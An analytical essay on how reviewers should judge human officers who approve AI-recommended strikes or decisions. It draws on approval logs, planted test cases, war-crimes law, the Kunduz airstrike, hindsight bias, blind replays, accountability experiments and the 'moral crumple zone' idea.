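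A larger problem is that the model includes only two explanations. The officer might have had a sensible reason to leave the picture shut, for instance because it was one of sixty tabs with the same label. Suppose the priors are 0.2 for a sensible reason, 0.3 for carelessness and 0.5 for nothing to read, and that an officer with a sensible reason is as likely as a careless one to leave an available picture unopened. The chance of carelessness after the finding is then 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.01 + 0.14), or about 0.58. The inventory nearly rules out that there was nothing to read, but it doesn't help distinguish carelessness from a sensible reason.

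The 0.94 figure should not be used in a disciplinary report, because it rests on invented numbers. No armed force appears to have published real ones, and a reviewer who already knows about the deaths may unconsciously choose numbers that produce a high result. The exercise is still useful because the reviewer has to ask how often innocent officers leave the same trace.

### Planted test cases

Some of those figures could come from testing approvers on cases with known answers. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Regulators in many countries require such systems, and airports use them both to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection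 for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

The tests exist partly because people often miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Planted threats make targets less rare, which should keep screeners alert. But a screener's score on a day with many planted guns may overstate how well they would do on a day without them.

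In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't measure attention to the X-ray screen alone. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some of the projected images used to test screeners look unrealistic, because of visual flaws or because the object could not plausibly lie in the bag that way. A screener who learns to spot the flaws may score well on projected images and still miss a real bomb.

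A targeting unit could insert a test recommendation for a building whose folder contains, one click away, a picture that contradicts it. If an officer opens the picture and rejects the recommendation, the officer was paying attention in that case. If 18 of 20 officers miss the picture, the display is probably the cause. The unit could also insert a version without the contradicting picture and record how quickly careful officers finish. This would replace the invented 0.6 in the calculation with a measured figure.

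It takes many tests to learn much about one person. An officer who misses 4 of 20 planted cases has an observed miss rate of 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 per cent. Even an officer who is usually careful can be careless on a particular morning.

Planted cases are much more dangerous in a live system for using force than at an airport, where a missed test at worst delays a suitcase. If an officer approves a planted target, a later step has to stop the strike. If that step fails, an aircraft may bomb a building that nobody suspects of anything. Even if it works, officers who know that the system catches some mistaken approvals may take less care over every approval. An officer who notices market stalls in a real case might also assume it is a test and waste time looking for the trick. The fake picture needs a permanent label, or it may turn up years later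 in another target folder as genuine evidence.

Planted tests in police face searches carry a similar risk. If a planted match shows a real person's face, an officer may recognise that person in the street and stop them. A synthetic face avoids this. Planted tests are safest when a mistake damages only a document, as with the deliberate errors in Draft One's police reports.

For strikes, replaying old cases in training seems better than planting false targets in live operations. Participants know they are being tested, so the results show what they can notice on a given screen rather than what they usually bother to look for. The results are still useful to a reviewer, because if attentive officers in a quiet room can't find the stalls in nine seconds, it is hard to blame a tired officer for missing them at 10:42.

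### Too many cases to read

Some approvers have access to all the evidence but time to read only a small part of it. Suppose an officer receives 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes, and needs fifteen minutes to read a folder properly. The officer can read at most 32 folders, so at least 88 must go unread, even though the contrary picture for any single strike is one click away and the officer has time to open it.

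Cigna set its doctors similar targets for other work. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for hospital discharge decisions, according to an article from ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. A doctor who worked there recalled colleagues telling her that four minutes wasn't enough for the cases "if you want to do a good job".

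*Stuck on Suggestions* cites some experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on automated advice and others in which time pressure reduced reliance. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a long queue alone that the officer stopped thinking.

The log of one approval is misleading on its own because it shows nine seconds and a shut tab but not the 119 other recommendations. A reviewer also needs the length of the queue at 10:42, the pace headquarters demanded, and what would have happened to an officer who fell behind. The times of the other approvals are useful too. An officer who spent nine seconds on every case, whether a rocket launcher in a desert or a building in a town, was probably not choosing which cases to examine closely. One who spent six minutes on buildings in towns and a few seconds on isolated vehicles was rationing attention sensibly, and the mistake may have been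 in a folder with no sign that it required more time.

The officer's options matter most. If unread recommendations could wait, or lapse without harm, approving them unread was a choice, and a hard one to defend when people might die. If the rules counted unanswered recommendations as approved, or a superior had ordered the officer to clear the queue by noon, much of the blame belongs to whoever set up the work. A reviewer would learn more about the approval at 10:42 from a nine o'clock message in which the officer wrote "I can't read these at this rate", and from the reply, than from the nine seconds. Those messages would probably be in a chat system or an email account, so whoever preserves the approval log has to preserve those as well.

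## By what standard should a reviewer judge the approver?

Suppose the intact log from 10:42 confirms what the officer told investigators, that the newer picture was not on the officer's screen. Whether that is a good defence depends on the accusation. A prosecutor who has to prove that the officer meant to bomb civilians will probably drop the case. A disciplinary board that has to decide whether the officer checked the building properly will ask why the officer relied on a picture more than three months old.

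### The facts as they appeared at the time

Lawyers often call the rule against hindsight in war the Rendulic rule, after the German general Lothar Rendulic. In late 1944 he was withdrawing an army from Finland into northern Norway, with Soviet troops in pursuit. His soldiers evacuated the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports, but the Soviets did not follow in the way he had expected. An American tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reports the case. The judges thought the evidence could well show, in retrospect, that the destruction had been unnecessary, but they acquitted him of that charge because they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

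Rendulic had a good excuse for not knowing more about what the Soviets were doing. He knew they had ships and land routes for an attack, but extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. An approver who could get a newer picture with one telephone call does not have that excuse.

The same judges were much stricter with generals who neglected their reports. They held that a commander cannot plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters, and that he must demand another report if the first is plainly inadequate. So the judgment that gave approvers their best-known defence does little to help one who didn't open a relevant tab. The comparison is inexact because these generals ran occupied territory for months and the reports described the killing of thousands of people, while a targeting officer may have only ninety seconds and one ambiguous comment to go on.

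Several states wrote their own versions of the rule when they joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the modern law on attacks. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces them in *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Verdragen van Genève van 12 augustus 1949*. Canada declared that commanders must decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", and that nobody can judge them on information that came to light later. Belgium's declaration also covers information the commander could feasibly have obtained. Both versions exclude a picture taken after the strike, but not one that already existed and that the officer could have had by asking.

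### When the approver has to ask for more

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this duty as binding customary law. Canada's declaration defines feasible as "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances, humanitarian and military.

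Just Security argues that the duty requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A commander under fire may have to act on the information at hand, but an officer can usually wait for a new picture of a building. In the full record for 10:42, the old picture was labelled 2 February, and the officer approved the strike on 14 May. The newer picture was not on the screen, but the date on the old one gave the officer good reason to ask for it.

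The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, set out a test of reasonableness in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. They assumed this person would make reasonable use of the information available to the perpetrator. They used a similar test for doubtful targets. Nobody may attack an object normally used by civilians unless the available information makes it reasonable to believe that the object serves a military purpose.

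A reviewer who applies the Galić test needs more than the display record. "The circumstances" include the queue, the deadline and the noise in the room. The information "available" to the officer includes the unopened tabs and perhaps the partner agency's archive. Whether the officer made "reasonable use" of a score of 0.87 depends on how the officer had been trained to use such scores.

According to The Cove, the usual test of the reasonable commander still applies to AI recommendations, but Australia has published no standard for how such a commander should handle them. The article suggests drills that would also produce evidence. The operator would read out the recommendation, its score, the model and any doubts about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. The legal officer would then ask, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" If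 the officer at 10:42 had answered "whether anyone has a newer picture" and approved anyway, a reviewer could easily conclude that the officer had breached the duty to verify.

### Honest but unreasonable mistakes

Lawyers disagree about an officer who sincerely believes that a building is a military store when no sensible person would.

One view is that a mistake should be excused only if it was both honest and reasonable. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* summarises a book in which historians, lawyers and ethicists reexamined the Rendulic case and concluded that today's law applies this standard to mistakes in combat. They also doubt Rendulic's acquittal, the most famous precedent on honest mistakes. In their view, he did not think it militarily necessary to devastate the whole of northern Norway, so he may not have made an honest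 mistake.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is more favourable to the officer. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind, and the article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. An officer who foolishly but truly believes that a market is a military store does not intend to attack civilians. The argument for this rule is that people who were merely bad at their jobs should not be labelled war criminals. The objection is that it gives officers a reason not to check their targets.

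The judges in Galić tried to find a middle position between intent and negligence but did not quite manage it. They held that a person attacks civilians "wilfully" if he acts recklessly, accepting the possibility that he will hit them, but not if he is merely negligent. In the next paragraph, however, they wrote that the prosecution must show he "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, and "should have been aware" is how lawyers usually describe negligence.

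A reviewer can resolve much of the disagreement by separating the state's responsibility from the officer's. Just Security argues that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike on a school lawful, though it may reduce or remove the blame on the person who held it. The United States takes a more lenient position, that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough to satisfy the law. On either view, a state can break the law of war through an unreasonable mistake even if nobody is guilty of a war crime.

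Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that accidents without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes, but does not accept that this gap is inevitable. She argues that targeting errors now tend to come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, so searching for one guilty person can put the responsibility in the wrong place. A reviewer who searches this way may blame the approver because the approver is the easiest person to find.

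The Rome Statute does contain the words "should have known", in Article 28, but they rarely help against an approver. They apply to a military commander whose subordinates commit crimes that the commander should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. They do not cover the commander's own mistaken belief about a building. (Just Security describes a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, but the statute reserves that one for civilian superiors.)

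### Choosing not to know

*Wilful blindness* means avoiding confirmation of a fact one already suspects. The Hostages tribunal applied the idea to General Walter Kuntze, who claimed never to have heard of the internment of Jews and Gypsies in his area, although reports addressed to him described it. The tribunal held that a commander "cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him". The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness more exactly in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Lawyers disagree about whether wilful blindness counts as knowledge under the Rome Statute.

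A single closed tab will seldom prove that an officer deliberately avoided evidence. The case is much stronger against an officer who switched off alerts about old imagery, or told analysts to stop sending comments on "routine" targets, because that officer arranged for the newer picture to be missing from the screen. To find this out, the reviewer needs the history of the alert settings and the officer's messages to staff, which a record of nine seconds would omit.

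Discipline is easier to impose than punishment for a war crime. American service members commit an offence under Article 92 of their military code if they neglect a duty that they knew or should have known they had. Just Security considers this the more realistic charge for an error like the one at Minab, because it requires no proof that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge requires a specific duty, so the reviewer has to find the order or training that made the officer responsible for checking the age of a picture.

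### The reasonable police officer

American courts judge police use of force by a test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried into a shop, saw a long queue and hurried out. A policeman found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, and he was injured in the encounter that followed. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), it added that they must consider the events leading up to the use of force, not only the moment of danger. A reviewer can therefore consider a software alert that sent officers to the scene.

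In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a situation close to that of an approver who says "it was not on my screen". An investigator in Alabama asked whether Bennie Herring was wanted, and a clerk in the next county found an active warrant in her computer. The investigator arrested Herring and found drugs and a pistol. The warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The clerk discovered the error within about fifteen minutes, too late to stop the arrest. By five votes to four, the Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, because the error was isolated negligence by someone other than the arresting officer. It indicated that it might have ruled differently if police had been reckless in keeping the database. Evidence of what an officer was told can therefore protect the officer, while a record of past database errors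 can count against the department.

The defence works differently under each test, and each requires different records.

| Question for the reviewer | Does "it was not on my screen" answer it? | Records needed besides the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer intend to attack civilians? | Usually, unless the officer knew from elsewhere | Calls, messages and room audio |
| How did the facts appear at the time? | Largely, but not for reports sent to the officer | Delivery and access records |
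| Did the officer make reasonable use of available information? | Partly | A list of what the officer could open |
| Did the officer do everything feasible to verify? | Often not | Requests, replies and the real deadline |
| Did the officer avoid finding out? | No, if the officer kept it off the screen | Alert settings and instructions to staff |
| Would a reasonable police officer have done the same? | Often, if nothing else gave a warning | What the officer saw and heard; the database's history of errors |

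### Kunduz, 2009

A German colonel's air strike in Afghanistan was judged by several of these tests, with different results. No software recommended the target, but investigators could list nearly everything the colonel knew.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the events that began on 3 September 2009, when insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the German base at Kunduz, and the insurgents got villagers to help drain the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, followed events from its command centre. From about 00:15 he had aircraft video showing the tankers, several vehicles and numerous people. He also had an informant, who said that everyone there was an insurgent. A captain checked this with the informant at least seven times by telephone, through an interpreter.

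When the first aircraft ran low on fuel, Klein obtained two American F-15s by declaring "troops in contact", although no German soldiers were in contact with the enemy. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. Klein refused and ordered them to drop two 500-pound bombs, which hit at 1:49. Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight, were among the dead. Nobody established how many people died. Germany paid the families of 91 dead, while its federal prosecutor thought about fifty people had been killed or injured.

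The prosecutor closed the case in April 2010. The war crime required Klein to have been certain that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed his account that he had expected none. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and the informant had been reliable a few days before. Everyone else in the command centre said they too had expected no civilian harm. The prosecutor also concluded that the strike was lawful, which ruled out a murder charge, and that any breach of NATO's rules of engagement was irrelevant to whether it was lawful.

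The prosecutor's reasoning is weaker than it looks where it relies on the match between the informant's description and the video. He accepted that the pilots could not have told Taliban from civilians by their clothes, so the video could confirm that there were tankers and a crowd, but not the only statement that mattered, that the crowd contained no civilians. Klein had one source for that statement, and all seven of his calls went to the same man.

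Other reviewers reached different conclusions. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilian dead and thought it "should have been apparent" that many civilians were near the trucks. A German parliamentary inquiry found in 2011 that Klein had partly violated the rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, but also that he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim for compensation, partly because it found that he could not objectively have foreseen that civilians were there. The prosecutor's finding about Klein's belief and the inquiry's finding about the rules can both be right, but the United Nations mission and the civil court disagree about what a careful person would have realised.

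Hanan complained to the European Court that Germany had not investigated properly. The Court had to decide whether the investigation was adequate; it could not retry Klein. In February 2021 it found no violation. It gave great weight to the radio recordings and thermal images, which investigators had secured at once and which nobody could have tampered with. These supported the finding about Klein's state of mind, so the Court saw no need to question more witnesses or to simulate the situation in the command centre. It did criticise Klein's involvement in some of the early interviews about his own strike.

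Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) called the finding of no violation unconvincing. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), ECCHR, a Berlin human rights group that has worked with Hanan, welcomed the ruling that Germany had a duty to investigate but was disappointed by the rest. Hanan objected that the prosecutor closed the case four days after Hanan filed his complaint, without hearing him, any other eyewitness or independent military experts. The Court answered that villagers could not have shed light on what Klein believed. That is a fair answer on intent but a poor one on whether his belief was reasonable, since people who lived there might have explained why a crowd would gather around free fuel at one in the morning.

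The prosecutor's decision lists the radio traffic and the video as evidence, but no recording of the informant's calls. Investigators depended on the captain's memory for the most important information Klein had.

### How the outcome changes the judgement

Klein's prosecutor set the number of dead aside when assessing what Klein had believed. Most reviewers would find that hard because of two biases. *Hindsight bias* makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened, and *outcome bias* makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly.

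Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney measured the effect among doctors in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only the harm, from permanent to temporary or the reverse. They then gave 112 practising anaesthetists one version of each case and asked whether the care had been appropriate.

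The severity of the injury significantly changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. The raters were experts judging their own field, and they had the same facts about the care in both versions. Every patient in the study was injured, so the results don't show how the experts would have rated the same care if nothing had gone wrong, and the difference between injury and no injury could be even larger.

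Pictures create an extra difficulty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that in court, once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even jurors can see it, and they struggle to forgive a specialist who missed it. A disciplinary board would react the same way to market stalls in a satellite image, particularly if someone had circled them in red.

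Software can also shift the blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study, published in June 2025, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. The other four varied whether an AI had caught the abnormality and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

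| Brain-bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often it misses | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants blamed the radiologist most when a machine had got the case right, and information about the machine's errors made them more lenient.

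The officer at 10:42 most resembles the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, since the software and the officer both mistook a market for a store. If the result carries over, a jury might be slightly too kind to approvers who follow bad advice. An officer who rejects a recommendation that later proves correct would be like the radiologist who overruled the AI, and could expect the harshest treatment, which gives approvers who know this a reason to approve. However, mock jurors reading a short summary are not military investigators, and wrongly approving a strike has different consequences from missing a bleed.

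A follow-up in 2026 by some of the same researchers suggests that jurors also respond to signs of effort. Nearly 75 per cent found against a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, and 53 per cent against one who had looked twice and made the same mistake. AJMC (2026) notes that the study could not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second look would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too. If an approval log shows that an officer opened a picture twice, the officer may look more careful to a jury without having understood the picture any better.

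### Replaying the screen for people who don't know

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome rarely makes them forget it. A better method is to find people who never knew it, show them what the officer saw, and count how many would have approved. Richard Semelka and colleagues proposed something similar for radiology in 2010, with outside radiologists reading a disputed scan blind. For the approval at 10:42 it could work like this:

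1. Someone outside the inquiry rebuilds the case from the stored images, with the same sizes, labels and tabs. They remove everything that arrived after 10:42 and disguise the place.
2. They mix it with perhaps 29 other real approvals of similar targets, some of which turned out well and some badly. Nobody taking part can then assume that a case is there because people died.
3. Qualified approvers from other units work through the cases alone, at the pace the officer had to keep. They can refuse, wait, open tabs and ask for more. If they ask for newer imagery of the yard, they get the reply that the officer got, "account not cleared".
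4. A second group does the same, but with the picture of the market stalls openly on the screen.
5. The organisers compare the two approval rates with each other and with the rates for the other cases. They decide beforehand what each result would mean, so that nobody can adjust the interpretation later.

With twenty people in each group, the results might fall into one of these patterns:

| Approve the original screen | Approve with the market visible | Likely explanation |
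|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The missing picture made the difference, and the officer acted as most peers would |
| 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The original screen already gave good reason to refuse |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Peers don't use the picture even when they have it, so the fault is probably in the display, the training or the workload |

The comparison with other cases matters because some approvers say yes to nearly everything. If the group approves 95 per cent of all thirty cases, its approval of this one proves little. As with planted test cases, a small group also gives only a rough estimate. If 14 of 20 approve, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent.

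A more basic limit is that common practice can be bad practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If every targeting officer approves strikes on three-month-old pictures, a replay will show that the officer at 10:42 did what other officers do, and the reviewer will still have to decide whether that is good enough.

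The replay also leaves out anything the officer knew from elsewhere. If a colleague had mentioned the market, the officer's approval would be indefensible even if all twenty peers approved. The method requires people with the right clearance who haven't heard of the case, and after Minab the American military probably has few of them. As in training, the volunteers also know that it is a test, and some may approve more freely because nobody will die.

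The European Court saw no need to simulate Klein's command centre, and a simulation probably wasn't needed to judge his state of mind. But a replay could have provided evidence on the question that divided the United Nations mission from the civil court. Other commanders could have watched the thermal video at the same speed and decided whether to bomb. They would also have needed to hear the informant, and without a recording they would have had only the captain's account of what the informant said.

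## Does being recorded make approvers more careful, or only easier to blame?

A reviewer replays the officer's screen only after the people at the market are dead. Armed forces and police might hope that a log also prevents some mistakes, because officers who expect to answer for an approval may check it more carefully. Some laboratory experiments support this, but a large field trial of police cameras found no sign that recording officers changed their behavior.

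### Experiments on answering for decisions

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right.

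The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. These were small-scale examples of careless approval, since the contrary evidence was on the same screen. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its recommendations were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent.

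In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces such errors. Students who were told beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to justify other things, such as their speed, did not help. An approval log that a headquarters uses mainly to count approvals per hour may therefore not make approvers more careful.

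Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this may only mean that careful pilots describe themselves that way. Airlines already test and record their pilots, so one more demand to explain themselves may have added little. A career targeting officer is probably more like the pilots than the students.

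Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. An officer who knows that headquarters wants more strikes can guess its view. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study that simulated a meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led people to stress what their key audiences would accept rather than the most accurate information.

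Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome. An officer accountable for the outcome has to explain why the building turned out to be a market, while one accountable for the process has to explain how they checked the building, whatever it turned out to be. In the experiments they reviewed, people accountable for the process usually weighed evidence more evenly, while those accountable for outcomes tended to defend earlier choices.

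An approval log suits process accountability because it covers every approval, not only those that ended in disaster. An inspector could pick some of last Tuesday's approvals at random and ask each officer how they had checked the age of the imagery. Nobody would yet know which buildings were markets, so the outcome could not bias the inspector's judgement.

The weakness is that officers may learn to go through the steps only for show, opening every tab for two seconds because the inspector counts tabs. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, accept that experiments have shown benefits from judging the process but argue that this research has blind spots. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" for intelligence work and recommends phased field trials to check that the benefits outweigh the harm. Armed forces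 could run such trials by varying how often inspectors question approvers and measuring how many planted errors the approvers catch in training.

### Accountability and AI advice

Recent research suggests that accountability can make people either less or more willing to rely on AI. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments on the subject. In one, experienced workers were more reluctant to use an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences if it was wrong. In another, people facing moral choices that affected real donations delegated them more often to an AI than to another person, apparently because this let them shift the responsibility. An approver who fears blame might therefore refuse sound recommendations, or approve bad ones and point to the score of 0.87.

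None of this separates the effect of being recorded from the effect of being blamed. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered an experiment that should. About 400 people will forecast demand for products, see an AI's forecast and then revise their own. The researchers will separately vary who bears the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. They measure reliance as

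(final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

so someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 scores 0.5. The trial runs until December 2027 and has no published results. It will also measure whether the forecasts were accurate, which matters because an approver can rely on advice less without checking it any better.

### Body cameras in Washington

Police body cameras offer a test outside the laboratory. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports an experiment they ran with the police in Washington, DC. The police randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without, and the researchers compared the two groups over about seven months.

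The best estimate was that cameras increased documented uses of force by 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 97 to a rise of about 245. Complaints from the public rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers a year, but this estimate was also too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading an average of about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the other officers.

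The cameras might have influenced both groups, since officers with and without them attended about a third of calls together. But the researchers found no change in either group after the cameras arrived. Street cameras and bystanders' phones might also have already made officers behave as well as recording could make them. But the effect of the officers' cameras was no larger at night, when fewer street cameras and phones are around.

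The result applies only partly to approval logs. The trial counted uses of force but did not assess whether each was justified, so cameras could have improved officers' judgement without changing the total. The counts also came from officers' own reports. Yokum and colleagues consider it implausible that cameras greatly reduced unreported force without changing reported force, but they had no data on this. An approver deciding at a desk whether to open a file may also be more likely to remember being recorded than an officer in a struggle.

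The most important difference may be whether people expect to be questioned about what they did. Skitka's students expected to be asked for a justification, whereas the Washington trial tested wearing a camera, not regular questioning about the footage. An armed force that opens its logs only after a disaster is repeating the Washington trial and should probably expect a similar result.

### When only refusals need a reason

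A log can also change decisions by adding work. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants' cases to its immigration staff for action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, training material and other documents obtained by a campaign group show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

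A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. A wrong acceptance costs the official *L*, in blame or bad conscience, a wrong rejection costs *R*, and writing a reason costs *c*. Accepting has an expected cost of *pL*. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R* + *c*. The official therefore rejects only if

*p* > (*R* + *c*) / (*L* + *R*)

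Suppose *L* and *R* are both 10 and a reason costs 4.

| Who has to give a reason | Chance of error above which the official rejects |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 |
| Only those who reject | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Only those who accept | 0.30 |

Under the Home Office's rule, an official who thinks a recommendation is 60 per cent likely to be wrong will still accept it. Requiring a reason for both acceptances and rejections removes this bias in theory, but less of it in practice. If an official can justify accepting by pasting in the tool's summary, which takes 1 unit of effort, while rejecting still takes 4, the threshold for rejecting falls only to 65 per cent. The form should therefore ask officials who accept for something the summary doesn't contain, such as the date of the newest document they read.

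The one-sided rule also means that the Home Office will have a record of its reasons for leaving people alone but not of its reasons for taking action, which a wrongly detained person would need.

The Home Office disputes that the tool pushes officials towards acceptance. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself put it into effect, because an official still has to enter the action in another system. This second step is a real safeguard only if that official looks at the case again rather than assuming that the acceptance was the check. There is also an innocent reason to ask about rejections, since developers can use the answers to find the tool's mistakes.

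The regulator accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, not whether the design was fair. Privacy International has since challenged the design itself. Its August 2025 complaint, described in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, argues that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The ICO doesn't appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

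For strikes on buildings, there is a good case for the opposite rule, which requires officers to give a reason when they approve but not when they refuse. The officer suffers little of the harm from a wrong strike, and making approval more laborious partly corrects for that. The same rule would be dangerous in missile defence, where hesitation can kill the people the officer is protecting.

Mock jurors blamed radiologists more harshly for overruling a correct AI, and no form can remove that blame. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror studies, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that when doctors avoid this risk by agreeing with the AI, patients face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. A targeting officer who agrees with the AI for the same reason may kill someone.

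### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), gives a name to the fear that logs will mainly produce people to blame. It compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over.

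Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described these wider problems, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

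An event log of that control room would have made the operators look worse, because it would have recorded the exact second they turned off the pumps but not the absence of a gauge that nobody had installed. The line at 10:42 has the same bias because it names only the officer.

Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, and a defender of the officer shouldn't either, because the last person is sometimes careless. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A camera inside the car showed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down until about a second before the crash, and records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme.

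The car had also recorded Uber's part in the crash. Its software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Federal safety investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention and also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

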